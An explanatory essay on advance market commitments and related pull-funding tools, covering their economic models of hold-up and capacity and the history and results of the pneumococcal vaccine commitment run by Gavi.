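# Advance market commitments and guaranteed purchases as a way to buy speed

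## Paying for work and paying for results

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that does not exist yet, open to any supplier whose version meets a published specification. It usually caps the price the supplier may charge later. Economists devised the AMC for vaccines that drug companies had little commercial reason to develop because the diseases were those of poor countries. Donors first tried it on a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments signed related contracts for vaccines that no regulator had yet approved. Part of the appeal is speed, since a supplier who knows that a buyer is waiting can start building sooner, but it is harder to say how much sooner and on what terms.

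An advance market commitment is a form of what economists call pull funding. A village that wants a bakery could use push funding, which pays for inputs such as a baker's wages and the rent on an oven. The baker keeps that money even if the bread is inedible. With pull funding, the village would instead promise to pay for good loaves and pay nothing until someone delivered them.

With push funding, which pays for work, the funder has to choose a recipient at the start and cannot easily tell hard work from idling. Pull funding pays only for results, so any team can try, and teams that doubt their own ideas stay out. But someone has to cover the costs until the results are paid for. Private firms, startups and university labs borrow at higher rates than governments do (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026, *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*), so pull funding gets more expensive the longer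 the wait for payment. It can also lower the odds of success if the team with the best idea has no cash. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, therefore describe pull funding as a supplement to research grants, not a replacement for them.

Clancy and colleagues suggest that a funder choose between the methods by asking whether it can state the problem, specify what a solution must do, and tell in advance who is most likely to produce one. Prizes and AMCs suit a funder who can do the first two but not the third. If the funder also knows the right team, a direct contract is usually better, because the funder need not compensate several teams for the risk of losing. A funder who cannot specify the solution cannot define success in advance, and can at most run a contest that rewards the best entry. Clancy and colleagues give the example of a policymaker who may know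 that AI systems pose safety risks but be unable to describe a verifiably safe system, or a test for one.

### Four kinds of promise

Suppose the village chooses pull funding. It could offer an inducement prize of £500 to the first person whose loaf passes a tasting. It could set up an AMC, adding £1 to the price of each of the first ten thousand good loaves, whoever bakes them, provided the baker keeps the price low afterwards. It could sign an advance purchase agreement with one baker for 2,000 loaves from an oven she has not built yet. If a baker already sells good bread but charges a high price because few people buy it, the village could give her a volume guarantee, a promise of a minimum number of sales in return for a lower price.

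| Form | Who may qualify | What triggers payment | Does payment grow with quantity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement prize | Anyone who meets the entry rules | Meeting the criteria, either first or better than rivals | No, the sum is fixed |
| Advance market commitment | Any supplier whose product meets the specification | The sale of a qualifying product | Yes, until the fund runs out |
| Advance purchase agreement | One named supplier | Delivery of the agreed product, sometimes with a deposit beforehand | Usually, up to the contracted quantity |
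| Volume guarantee | One named supplier of an existing product | Orders that fall short of the promised minimum | The guarantor's bill grows with the shortfall |

Prizes are the oldest of these methods. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. The DARPA Grand Challenge, run by the US military's research agency, gave $2 million to the fastest driverless vehicle to complete a desert course. There is little evidence that such prizes produce more innovation. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reviewed the literature and found only one study that established a causal effect of inducement prizes on inventive output. The study covered English farm-technology competitions between 1839 and 1939, and in one version of the analysis an extra medal was associated with 8% more patents.

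The term AMC is used both for a guaranteed sale and for a subsidy paid only if a sale happens. Teo, in *How do advance market commitments and volume guarantees shape healthcare markets?*, describes a commitment to buy at an agreed price and volume. In the original vaccine design, donors only topped up the price of whatever poor countries chose to order, so a firm could meet every technical requirement and still earn nothing. This was deliberate, because nobody can list every property of a useful vaccine ten years ahead. Chertman (2022), in *Creating Advanced Market Commitments and Prizes for Pandemic Preparedness*, treats the countries' share of the price as a "kill switch" that lets them reject a product that meets the technical requirements but fails in clinical use. The philosopher Jorn Sonderholm objected that customers can also choose badly. As Navarro (2019) summarizes the argument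 in *Advanced Market Commitments*, governments might order a medically inferior vaccine for cultural reasons and spend the donors' money on it.

The term "advance purchase agreement" is used even more loosely. The World Resources Institute treats it as another name for an AMC, but a latecomer with a better product can claim money from an AMC, while an advance purchase agreement pays only the firm that signed it. Mission Possible Partnership's *Offtake agreement*, a guide for industrial projects, calls such agreements essential to a project's final investment decision because lenders want to see a credible customer. Payment doesn't have to depend on quantity. Britain's health department pays drug companies a fixed annual fee for access to effective antibiotics, which makes sense because doctors should use them sparingly.

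A volume guarantee is for a product that already exists, or nearly does, but costs too much. Suppliers charge a high price because they expect few orders, and buyers order little because the price is high. Teo's example is a mosquito net made by the chemical company BASF, with two insecticides chosen to work against resistant mosquitoes. A four-year guarantee supported the supply of 35 million nets, and BASF committed to cutting their cost by an average of 40%. The Gates Foundation and other funders made a similar deal for contraceptive implants. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Guaranteed Impact*, they pledged to make up any shortfall in demand, while the manufacturers lowered prices and raised output. If demand meets the forecast, the guarantor pays nothing. One risk is that a guarantee to one firm may keep others out of the market afterwards.

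### Why markets leave some products unmade

Most products don't need pull funding. A firm that expects enough sales at a good price will go ahead anyway, and a donor's promise would only give it extra money. Pull funding makes sense for products that are worth far more to society than their maker can earn from them. In August 2026 the Center for Global Development, a research organisation in Washington, gave COVID-19 vaccines as an example. The capacity to make three billion courses a year was worth an estimated $5,800 per course to the world, while buyers paid between $6 and $40.

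Some of that gap exists because benefits reach people who do not pay for them. A vaccinated person is less likely to infect others, who pay the manufacturer nothing for that protection. Carbon removal is the extreme case, because everyone gets the cooler climate whether or not they pay.

Imitators also reduce what an inventor earns. If rivals can copy a product cheaply, competition drives its price down towards the cost of production and the inventor never recovers the cost of the research. The usual remedy is a patent, which lets the inventor charge a monopoly price for some years. The Development Innovation Lab (2023), a research group at the University of Chicago, notes that this price excludes many people who would benefit, especially the poorest.

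A few governments buy most of the world's vaccines, and once a company has built its factory, they can bargain the price down until it is too low to repay the investment. Economists call this hold-up. A company that expects it will build a smaller factory or none at all. Political pressure also keeps prices down in a crisis, because voters and officials will not tolerate a firm charging anything close to what a pandemic vaccine is worth to them.

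An AMC tries to get round the patent problem by using two prices. Donors add a top-up to each early sale to reward the research, which gives the company a reason to start. In return, the company accepts a cap on what it charges the customer, close to the cost of making one more dose, so that poor countries can afford it. Because donors fix the top-up before the company spends its money, an AMC also weakens the threat of hold-up, provided the company believes the donors' promise.

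### From *Strong Medicine* to a $10 billion slate

By about 2000, the economist Michael Kremer, who later won a Nobel prize, was writing about how governments could create a market for vaccines that firms were neglecting. He and Rachel Glennerster set out the proposal at length in *Strong Medicine* (2004), with malaria as a leading example. They wanted to concentrate the reward on a single supplier and rely on the price cap to protect buyers. Later designers were less sure, because competing suppliers hold down prices and cover for each other's shortages. But reserving money for the second and third entrants weakens the incentive to be first, which is a serious drawback when no vaccine exists. Opening an AMC to all suppliers therefore brings back a little of the imitation problem.

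The Center for Global Development then convened a working group, with Gates Foundation money, to find out whether lawyers could write such a promise into a contract. *Making Markets for Vaccines* (Barder 2005), a brief on the group's conclusions, said they could, using generally accepted legal practice. The full report, by co-chairs Levine, Kremer and Albright (2005), has chapters called "A market not a prize" and "$3 billion per disease". For malaria, sponsors would underwrite a price of $15 for each of the first 200 million treatments, or $3 billion in total (Pharmacy Times 2005). The figure was meant to match what a company earns from an ordinary commercial medicine, and Navarro cites a 2007 calculation that put comparable revenue at $3.1 billion in present value. An independent committee would settle disputes over whether a vaccine qualified.

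G7 finance ministers called the idea potentially powerful within two months of the report's launch. But Light (2005), in *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines*, argued that the report gave governments and foundations poor advice and that the model would not secure a lasting supply of vaccines.

Two decades on, AMCs remain rare. The pneumococcal AMC launched in 2009 with $1.5 billion, and Frontier, a group of buyers led by the payments company Stripe, has committed $1.8 billion to buying carbon removal. The Center counts only a handful of others, which it attributes to high costs, slow design work and a shortage of institutions able to run them. Clancy and colleagues add that government budget rules make it hard to commit money years before any payout, and that a pull programme can go a long time without visible results even when it is working as intended, which is another obstacle inside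 government.

The Market Shaping Accelerator, a team founded at the University of Chicago to design such schemes, has commitments ready that would cost about $10 billion to $12 billion. More than four fifths would go to two pandemic projects, with roughly $3.5 billion for antiviral drugs that work against many viruses and $4.7 billion to $6.4 billion for a universal COVID-19 vaccine. The plans also include a vaccine to reduce methane from livestock, at about $700 million, and rewards for finding new uses for old drugs. As of August 2026, only two projects had launched, a test for sepsis in newborns ($60 million) and sensors for safe drinking water (about $12 million). Together they make up less than 1% of the total, and both still needed funding.

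The Accelerator's director wrote the Center's August account, which ends by inviting funders to get in touch. The post is addressed to people made rich by the AI boom, whose giving the director expects to reach between $37 billion and $100 billion a year. This interest in raising money is a reason for some caution about the post's numbers, such as a return of more than $1,000 in benefits for each dollar spent on the antivirals, and about its claim that money and institutions are lacking. Rethink Priorities pointed to a possible weakness in the case for AMCs themselves, since it is not very clear when a funder should prefer one to a prize or a grant, and the pneumococcal scheme did not test whether an AMC can prompt new research. Still, the director's admission that the Accelerator never tried to raise money for the antivirals, because $3.5 billion looked out of reach, is believable and lends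 some support to the claim that money is lacking.

The Center proposes a permanent "AMC bank" to fill the institutional gap. It would standardise contracts, hold funders to their promises over many years, arrange independent checks on results and make the payments. The World Bank held the donors' money for the pneumococcal AMC, and development banks could do the same for other schemes within their remit. Many of the smaller proposals, and those with no link to development, have no institution to do this. It is undecided who would host the bank.

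### A result, a quantity, a date

A funder who signs any of these promises may want a working product, a large amount of it, or an early start to deliveries, and a contract can secure one of these without the others. A prize for the first effective malaria vaccine pays in full when one laboratory has a vaccine that works, even if it can make only a thousand doses. The $3 billion scheme of 2005 would have paid for 200 million treatments, but it would have paid no more for faster delivery. A sole supplier with a factory that makes 50 million treatments a year would collect the $3 billion in four years. With a factory a fifth of that size, it would collect the same amount in twenty. The company would rather have its money sooner, but the larger factory costs more to build and brings in no extra money from the fund. Kremer and colleagues point out that under any AMC that only adds a fixed sum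 to each dose, more capacity merely speeds up the payments.

A prize for the first finisher sets off a race, but it rewards beating a rival, so an entrant with no serious rival can take its time.

Writing dates into the promise is not enough either. In 2007 the US Congress ordered fuel suppliers to blend rising volumes of biofuel into petrol on a fixed schedule. This was a legal mandate rather than an AMC, but it guaranteed demand in much the same way. Corn ethanol met its targets through 2022, but ethanol made from the fibrous parts of plants fell so far short that regulators repeatedly lowered the required volumes. Making more corn ethanol only required more factories using a process that engineers already understood, and guaranteed demand was enough to get them built. The fibrous kind still needed scientific advances, which the schedule did not produce.

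## How a binding promise to buy changes what suppliers build

A guaranteed market was enough to get corn ethanol factories built, but a vaccine maker with a guaranteed buyer may still build a small factory. One reason is hold-up, which arises because the maker pays for the plant before settling the price. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) presents the first formal model of an AMC and uses it to analyze how this sequence affects the size of the plant. In the model, a large and entirely trustworthy subsidy can leave the plant the same size as it would have been without one.

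### Why the plant is too small

The model has a firm, a poor country, and a donor who buys vaccine on the country's behalf. If there is to be an advance market commitment, the donor starts by putting a fund in escrow and setting the top-up per dose. The firm then spends money on research, capacity or both, and cannot get it back. After that, the donor and the firm bargain over price and quantity for all future years at once. Each sale earns the firm a top-up until the fund runs out, and sales then continue without top-ups.

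Kremer and colleagues assume Nash bargaining, in which the two sides choose the quantity that gives them the largest joint gain and split that gain in fixed proportions. If the talks fail, both get nothing. The cost of the plant doesn't affect the split, because the firm has already spent that money.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B(q) | Health benefit of q doses a year |
| α | Weight the donor gives to that benefit, between 0 and 1 |
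| P(q) = αB′(q) | What the donor would pay for one more dose |
| D(p) | Number of doses the donor would want at price p |
| R | Cost of the research |
| Q, K | Capacity the firm installs, and the cost of each unit of it |
| r, κ = rK | Interest rate, and the yearly cost of financing one unit of capacity |
| c | Cost of making one dose once the plant exists |
| β | The firm's share of the joint gain, between 0 and 1 |
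| F, s | Size of the fund, and the top-up per dose |

If the donor owned the firm, it would add capacity until one more dose was worth just what it cost, with the plant included:

Q^IN = D(c + κ)

A separate firm pays for the whole plant but keeps only the share β of what the plant earns. Its profit is

π(Q) = (β/r)[αB(Q) − cQ] − KQ

and the capacity that makes this as large as possible is

Q^NA = D(c + κ/β)

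The superscripts IN and NA stand for "integrated" and "no AMC". Because κ is divided by β, a firm that expects a quarter of the gain treats each dollar of capacity cost as four dollars. The production cost c is not divided by β because the firm spends it after the bargain. Since demand falls as the price rises, Q^NA is always smaller than Q^IN. The amount the firm builds rises with its bargaining power, from almost nothing when it has almost none to nearly the right amount when it has nearly all of it.

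### A plant that costs $100 million

Suppose the plant costs $100 million and the vaccine it makes will be worth $200 million more to the donor than it costs to produce. Building the plant would leave the donor and the firm $100 million better off combined. But the firm expects to get only a quarter of the $200 million, or $50 million. It would lose $50 million on the plant, so it doesn't build it.

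A fund of $50 million looks like the obvious remedy, and it would be enough if the firm could keep all of it. In the model, however, every sale needs both sides' consent even when an AMC is in place, and without a sale there is no top-up. The fund therefore becomes part of what they bargain over, and the firm gets a quarter of that too. It breaks even when

0.25 × (200 + F) = 100

which gives a fund of $200 million. (If the vaccine might fail, the fund would have to be larger still.) The firm collects the whole $200 million in top-ups, but the donor bargains the rest of the price down until it is $100 million less than the cost of production.

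The bigger fund costs the donor no more in the end, but the donor has to find four times as much money at the start. It puts in $200 million and receives three quarters of $400 million, so it comes out $100 million ahead. If it instead made a $50 million payment that the firm kept in full, it would receive three quarters of $200 million, which would also leave it $100 million ahead after the payment.

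The escrow also matters because it keeps unspent money from going back to the donor. If the donor could recover that money, each dollar of top-up would be a dollar it lost by agreeing to a sale, so the fund would add nothing to the gains the two sides bargain over. The firm would still expect $50 million and would not build, however large the fund was.

Kremer and colleagues found that giving the firm a right to sell at the AMC price without the donor's consent can backfire. As long as the top-up exceeds the cost of a dose, the firm will always use this right, so it can no longer threaten to withhold the vaccine. The donor is sure of its doses while the fund lasts and can bargain harder. If the firm's share β is low enough, it builds less capacity than it would with no AMC. A permanent guarantee at a price that covers production and capacity would solve the problem, but few donors can commit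 money forever.

### A small plant collects the same fund

Suppose the firm could also build a plant a tenth the size of the one considered so far, for $10 million, with a joint gain of $20 million to split later. If the $200 million fund adds a fixed sum to the price of each dose, the small plant draws on it a tenth as fast. But the money left in escrow earns interest, so the slower payments are worth as much in total. The small plant earns the firm 0.25 × (20 + 200) − 10, or $45 million, while the large one only breaks even. The firm therefore builds the small plant, and the donor loses $35 million.

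In the paper's notation, the firm's profit under a plain per-dose subsidy is π(Q) + βF. The second term doesn't depend on capacity, so the firm still installs D(c + κ/β). The subsidy has exactly zero effect on capacity only because the interest stays in the fund. If a bank collected the interest, waiting would cost the firm money, and even a plain subsidy would encourage a somewhat larger plant. A firm that borrows at a higher rate than the escrow account earns has a similar reason to hurry.

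Tying the money to committed capacity fixes this. Under what Kremer and colleagues call a supply commitment, a firm that promises a tenth of the target quantity can draw at most a tenth of the fund. A firm that builds the small plant can then draw only $20 million and breaks even, just as it would with the large one. If the fund is slightly above $200 million, the large plant is more profitable. The firm's profit is now π(Q) + βFQ/q̂, where q̂ is the target quantity, so each extra unit of capacity brings in more of the fund.

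This still falls short of Q^IN. The donor pays the same rate for every unit of capacity, so attracting the last unit means paying more for all the others, and the donor stops early. An all-or-nothing contract avoids that by paying only if the firm produces Q^IN. The smallest fund that will persuade the firm to sign is

F = [π(Q^NA) − π(Q^IN)]/β

In the original example, if the large plant is the only option, the firm earns nothing if it doesn't build and loses $50 million if it builds without help, so the formula again gives $200 million. Paying for doses is safer than paying for the factory, because a firm could build a shabby factory, take the money and abandon it.

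The value of the tie depends on the model's inputs. In *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*, Snyder, Begor and Berndt (2011) ran a similar model with round figures for that market: a $1.5 billion fund, a top-up of $3.50 on a tail price of $3.50, and demand for 200 million doses a year. With the tie, a single supplier would make all 200 million. Without it, the supplier would make 55 million, and the net benefit would fall from $9.1 billion to $1.7 billion. Ignoring interest, the fund would last just over two years with the tie and nearly eight without it.

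These results depend heavily on assumptions about cost and demand. Snyder and colleagues assumed that capacity costs $4 per annual dose, although the drug company GlaxoSmithKline's new factory in Singapore had cost about $1.40. They added the rest to account for the bargaining power that a firm with spare capacity might lose in richer countries. When they raised the cost to $10, the tied fund attracted no supply, while the plain one still got 32 million doses a year. With uncertain demand, the tied fund again got no doses, while the plain one got 37 million. A firm that has promised a large volume is stuck with an idle plant if countries don't order, so it may refuse to sign.

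The Economic Expert Group, which advised on the pneumococcal scheme, told donors in *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2008) that $1.5 billion was enough but that the original design was unlikely to add much manufacturing capacity. It recommended supply commitments, and suggested that donors make these acceptable to firms by paying more of the money early, guaranteeing some purchases, or both. The members all agreed about the flaw, but not about every remedy. Kremer, Levin and Snyder belonged to the group, so their later model is not an independent check on its advice.

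Competition might make the tie unnecessary, but the two models differ on this. In the calculations by Snyder and colleagues, two suppliers with an untied fund make 187 million doses a year and three make the full 200 million, because each tries to take the money before its rivals do. In the 2020 model, an untied fund leaves capacity unchanged however many suppliers there are. Each firm's reward depends on what it adds to the group's total gain, and an extra plant adds nothing if the other plants would have used up the fund without it. A race for the money seems closer to how separate companies behave. Still, a designer who expects only one or two suppliers, as the pneumococcal advisers did, would be unwise to rely on competition.

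A price cap can lead a firm to build a larger plant, as well as keeping vaccines affordable. In the bargaining model, the two sides always agree to use the whole plant, so nobody is priced out even without a cap. But a firm can keep its plant small to bargain for a higher price, because scarce doses are worth more to the donor. A cap at c + κ removes that incentive and, together with a suitable payment at the start, raises capacity to Q^IN. The contract must also oblige the firm to keep supplying, because it could otherwise threaten to stop production unless the donor lifted the cap. The Economic Expert Group pointed out that firms want a higher tail price if the obligation is long, to cover what may go wrong in the later years.

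### Building now or waiting for news

The hold-up model lets the firm choose how much to build, but not when. Even a firm that trusts the buyer completely may want to wait until it knows more about future demand. *Providing Certainty* (Choi, Schlom and Zhu, 2026) shows that this gives the buyer a separate reason to make a binding promise.

In their opening example, an investment costs 6 and earns 1 in each of two periods, or only 1 in total if the firm waits for the second. Investing at once therefore loses 4 without a subsidy. The government offers one, but its budget is equally likely to turn out comfortable or tight, and each unit of subsidy costs it 1 if the budget is comfortable and 2 if it is tight. The cheapest way to cover the firm's loss is to promise 8 if the budget is comfortable and nothing if it is tight. But the firm then does better by waiting and investing only if it will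 get the 8. To get it to invest at once, the government has to promise 5 if the budget is comfortable and 3 if it is tight. The average subsidy is still 4, but the expected cost to the government rises from 4 to 5.5.

The same reasoning applies to an advance market commitment for a vaccine, where an earlier start raises the odds of having a product in time and news keeps arriving about how serious the disease is. Under the best commitment, the government buys more doses than would otherwise be efficient if the disease fades, because a firm that fears being left with no orders will delay its research. This assumes that the government cannot base its payment on when the firm began. If it could verify the start date, it could refuse to pay firms that started late and would not need to buy unwanted doses.

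### Missing research and missing factories

For a vaccine already in late trials, most of the research is done, but there aren't enough factories to make it. Kremer and colleagues call such a vaccine a technologically close target. A malaria vaccine was a distant target in 2004 because nobody yet had a product good enough to manufacture.

The plain top-up that fails for close targets can work for distant ones. A firm deciding whether to begin research compares the cost R with everything it would earn afterwards, including its share of the fund. It goes ahead if

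F ≥ [R − π(Q^NA)]/β

The fund's payout speed makes no difference here, as long as the total is large enough. When the vaccine arrives, the plant will still be too small, and the donor will need one of the tied designs to enlarge it. The original AMC was therefore a reasonable answer to the problem its inventors had in mind, but a poor one for the nearly finished product to which donors later applied it.

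A product's distance from market also affects what the firm and the donor know about its cost. When a vaccine is close to market, the firm has a good idea of its production cost but the donor does not, so terms that would satisfy a high-cost firm overpay a low-cost one. Years earlier, neither side knows the cost, and the donor can strike a bargain based on the average. Kremer and colleagues show that this can make a distant product cheaper for the donor overall, even though the donor must also pay for research, provided the firm's bargaining share is low and the research is not too expensive. Their model leaves out a disadvantage they mention in a shorter review published the same year: researchers working on a distant product may know far more than the donor about whether it could succeed.

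A distant target is hard to specify, so it matters that countries pay a share of the price (the copayment) and can stop a sale by refusing. The donor could not be relied on to reject a useless vaccine itself. Suppose the firm in the $100 million example skips the real work and produces, at no cost, a worthless vaccine that technically qualifies. The donor would like to refuse it, but neither side can touch the $200 million in escrow without a sale, so both gain from a sham purchase that lets them split the money. The firm would get a quarter, or $50 million, whereas it would only have broken even on a real vaccine.

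A country that has to pay even a few cents per dose will not order a worthless vaccine, so the top-up stays in escrow. In the model, a tiny copayment is enough to prevent such orders. The copayment also protects donors if a vaccine is no longer needed. If genetic engineering wiped out the mosquitoes that carry malaria, countries would not order even an excellent malaria vaccine, and the fund would not be wasted on it.

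For a close target, donors can inspect the product before they commit any money, so a copayment is less useful as a test of the product and may do harm. It can deter governments that would otherwise have adopted the vaccine, and a country in the bargaining can use its veto to claim some of the top-up, which leaves the firm with less reason to build. Kremer and colleagues calculated that an increase of about 5% in vaccinations would have justified dropping the pneumococcal scheme's 20-cent copayment, even if donors had excellent alternative uses for the money. They suggest treating a new vaccine rather like a free sample.

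Rewarding several suppliers is also easier to justify for a close target, because the first vaccine is already on its way. For a distant target, donors could concentrate the money on one winner and write penalties for interrupted supply into its contract, though such contracts are hard to design and enforce over many years.

### Paying too much and paying too little

The lowest price a firm will accept can be well above the manufacturing cost, because the top-up may not cover the whole plant and the firm may worry that richer countries will demand the same low price. Donors should therefore judge a price by whether firms will accept it, although activists complained that the pneumococcal scheme's $3.50 a dose was more than the vaccine cost to make. Donors have to guess the minimum price, and guessing too low does much more damage than guessing too high.

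To see how much more, Kremer and colleagues compared $3.50 with a price of $2. They estimated that each dose saves 0.063 years of healthy life. Suppose the donor could spend the $1.50 it saves on another health programme that gains a healthy year for $1,638, which was the average income per person in the eligible countries. That would add about 0.0009 years. If the lower price drives the firms away, the loss is about 0.061 years per dose, even after the donor spends the whole cost of the dose elsewhere. The lower price is therefore worth trying only if the chance of a refusal is below 1.5%. (The main text of their paper gives 4%, which implies a better alternative use of the money.)

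That threshold depends heavily on what else the donor could fund. If the donor knows of a programme that gains a healthy year for $150, it can accept a 25% risk of refusal, and hard bargaining begins to seem reasonable. The calculation also assumes that firms only accept or refuse. A higher price might also lead them to build larger plants, which would strengthen the case for paying more. Snyder and colleagues modelled a single supplier whose costs the donor did not know. In that model, raising the tail price from $3.50 to $3.75 increased expected supply from 164 million to 200 million doses a year. The net benefit, after deducting the extra payments, rose from $7.5 billion to $8.7 billion.

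Generous terms are awkward to defend later if the firm's costs turn out to be low, because the firm makes a large profit and critics, who by then know the true cost, can call the scheme a giveaway. The donor could reduce that profit by offering worse terms to any firm that reports high costs, which gives a low-cost firm less to gain from overstating its costs. But if costs really are high, those worse terms mean fewer people get the vaccine.

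## The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The pneumococcal scheme was the first AMC that donors carried from pledge to closure. In 2007 Italy pledged $635 million, Britain $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the Gates Foundation $50 million each, for a total of $1.5 billion. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated at the time that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries every year.

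The donors had considered six diseases. A pilot for malaria, HIV or tuberculosis would have tested whether an AMC can draw firms into early research. But a pneumococcal vaccine against seven strains had been on sale since 2001, and two better ones, against ten and thirteen strains, were already in late trials. According to Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), the donors chose pneumococcus because it would quickly show whether the promise increased supply. The pilot therefore tested only whether an AMC could get factories built for a nearly finished product.

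### The terms and the first tender

Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries with donors' money, ran the scheme from its launch in 2009. Any firm with a qualifying vaccine could sign a ten-year contract to supply a fixed number of doses a year, at no more than $3.50 each, to 73 eligible countries. Gavi paid that price, with a small contribution from the country. The donors' target was 200 million doses a year, and a firm that promised a share of those doses earned the same share of the $1.5 billion. The Economic Expert Group had recommended tying payment to capacity in this way.

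In March 2010 GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year. This was 15% of 200 million, so each firm earned 15% of the fund, or $225 million. Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works* gives the top-up as an extra $3.50 a dose, so a firm received $7 for each early dose. At $3.50 a dose, $225 million covers about 64 million doses, or 21% of the 300 million in the contract. If countries ordered the full quantity from the start, the top-up would run out in just over two years, and the firm would supply at the tail price for nearly eight more. Over the whole contract, the top-up averages 75 cents a dose.

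The guarantee of sales was much weaker. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, placed the orders, and it had to buy only 20% of the annual quantity in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. On a contract for 300 million doses, that adds up to 13.5 million. The manufacturers told Boston Consulting Group that they considered this guarantee irrelevant. They planned their factories around Gavi's forecasts of what countries would order, so they still bore most of the risk of weak demand.

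The contracts also did little to reward an early start. A firm could propose to begin supplying up to five years later and still earn the same share of the fund, although it would wait longer for the money. GSK's 30 million doses a year were due from January 2012 and Pfizer's from January 2013. Both firms agreed to supply smaller quantities while they expanded production.

### Four more tenders

Gavi held five tenders in all, and Gavi's *1st supply agreements* records what each firm promised and received.

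| Signed | Doses promised per year | Share of the fund | Tail price at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | GSK 30 million, Pfizer 30 million | $450 million | $3.50 |
| December 2011 | GSK 18 million, Pfizer 18 million | $270 million | $3.50 |
| July 2013 | GSK 24 million, Pfizer 26 million | $375 million | $3.40 |
| April 2018 | Pfizer 19 million | $142.5 million | $2.95 |
| June 2020 | Serum Institute of India 10 million | $75 million | $2.00 |

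Competition had little to do with the early price cuts. In 2013 Pfizer agreed to lower its price to $3.40 and then to $3.30, including on doses still due under its older contracts. In return, Gavi added a volume guarantee to the AMC, promising payment for 80% of the doses under contract for 2013 to 2015. The deal suggests that Pfizer valued guaranteed sales enough to accept a lower price. Under pressure from buyers and campaigners, GSK later cut its price to $3.05 and Pfizer to $2.90.

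The designers had hoped for a third, cheaper manufacturer by about 2015. The Serum Institute's vaccine qualified only in 2019, and its price of $2.00 was 43% below the starting price. *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (Usher, 2020) reported that donors withdrew the AMC's remaining money two days after Serum signed and moved it to a new COVID-19 fund. Gavi's allocations leave $187.5 million unspent, though Health Policy Watch's *US$ 8.8 Billion Pledged for Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* put the transfer at $177.5 million. By then, GSK and Pfizer had secured $1.24 billion of the $1.31 billion that Gavi allocated. The tenders are over, but the supply contracts run until 2029.

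### How many children the vaccine reached

Shipments rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to 107 million in 2014, and annual distribution passed 160 million in 2016. In 2020, the AMC's last year, Gavi's countries bought 139 million doses, 14% fewer than in 2019 (Precision Vaccinations, 2021, citing Gavi's final annual report on the scheme). By the end of 2019, Gavi counted more than 215 million children immunised in 60 countries. It raised its estimate to 225 million in June 2020.

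Coverage in Gavi's countries reached 49% of infants in 2019, just ahead of the world average of 48%. India held the figure down because it has almost a third of the births in Gavi's countries but did not begin using the vaccine until 2017, and then in only five states. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the programme would have been about 50% larger if India had adopted this vaccine as readily as an earlier one against *Haemophilus influenzae* type b (Hib), another cause of pneumonia and meningitis. They also estimate that dropping the 20-cent copayment for every country would have been justified if it had even a 9% chance of persuading India to adopt the vaccine.

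Use of the vaccine has kept growing since the AMC closed. In 2025, 71% of the world's infants received three doses, according to Stop Pneumonia's *Historic Milestone*, with 70% coverage in Africa but only 34% in the Western Pacific. Twenty-three low- and middle-income countries, including China and Egypt, still did not offer the vaccine.

Estimates of the lives saved vary with the date and the model. In early 2020, Kremer and colleagues estimated 700,000. Boston Consulting Group had estimated 230,000 to 290,000 deaths averted through 2015 and expected more than 3 million by 2030 if vaccination continued. The scheme's original aim was 7 million by 2030. Most of the difference between the two 2030 figures reflects new research on how many children the disease kills, since the rollout was roughly on schedule.

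All of these estimates measure the vaccine's effect. They would also measure the AMC's effect only if no child in these countries would have been vaccinated without the AMC. That is very unlikely, because Gavi had a large vaccine budget of its own. By March 2015, the AMC had paid $851 million in top-ups, and Gavi had spent another $1.18 billion on the same vaccines.

### Research that was already finished

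The AMC did not speed up the first two vaccines. GSK and Pfizer both finished on the timetables they had set before the donors made their pledge, and both had good reasons to go ahead without it. Pfizer's seven-strain vaccine was earning nearly $2 billion a year by 2006, and the thirteen-strain version was meant to replace it. A final evaluation for Gavi, done after the pilot ended in 2020, found no evidence that the scheme had sped up research on any of the other candidates.

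The slow arrival of a third supplier is weaker evidence against pull funding than it looks, because the vaccine is hard to make. For each strain, a manufacturer has to make a different sugar in bulk and attach it to a carrier protein, so a ten-strain vaccine requires ten such processes. One company told Boston Consulting Group that it needed a research team of 150 people from the earliest phases. Merck, which had far more experience than most entrants, failed in mid-stage trials. Serum also had grants and technical help from the Gates Foundation, so it is hard to credit Serum's success to the AMC. The AMC may have kept some firms working on the vaccine by showing that poor countries would buy it in large quantities, but only one, Panacea Biotec of India, said that the AMC had led it to give its vaccine higher priority. Panacea had still not brought one to market when the fund closed.

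The AMC did encourage a smaller kind of innovation. GSK and Pfizer developed four-dose vials, which take up less room in a clinic's refrigerator and cost less to fill. The companies had to add a preservative and run new clinical studies. Gavi's final evaluation judged the vials important for expanding supply and lowering the price.

### Factories that grew as far as the contracts

The evidence that the AMC increased capacity is better, though much of it comes from the firms. GSK spent $510 million on a plant in Singapore that makes several vaccines for poorer markets, but it had decided to build the plant in 2004, before anyone announced a pilot. Pfizer invested $200 million in its Irish factory in 2011 and said that AMC orders had prompted the investment, though a company hoping for more AMC contracts has a reason to say this. Still, Pfizer invested a year after signing its first contract,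 and it already had a profitable market in rich countries that it could have served first.

Even so, supply fell short by up to 29 million doses from 2012 to 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in an estimated 23 countries. As a result, up to 26 million children were born without access to it. The shortages delayed countries that had planned to start in 2012 or 2013 by more than a year on average.

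Boston Consulting Group attributes the shortages mainly to technical trouble in scaling up a complicated product. But UNICEF had also chosen to buy less than its forecasts called for. In the first tender, it awarded 60 million doses a year and held back 70% of the fund, hoping to attract new manufacturers and lower prices. GSK and Pfizer might never have sold doses beyond those awards, and they told the evaluators that they could not justify the extra capacity. Because the money depended on promised capacity, the awards limited how much the companies built. Holding money back for a third supplier therefore probably slowed the first two, and the third did not arrive until the shortages were over.

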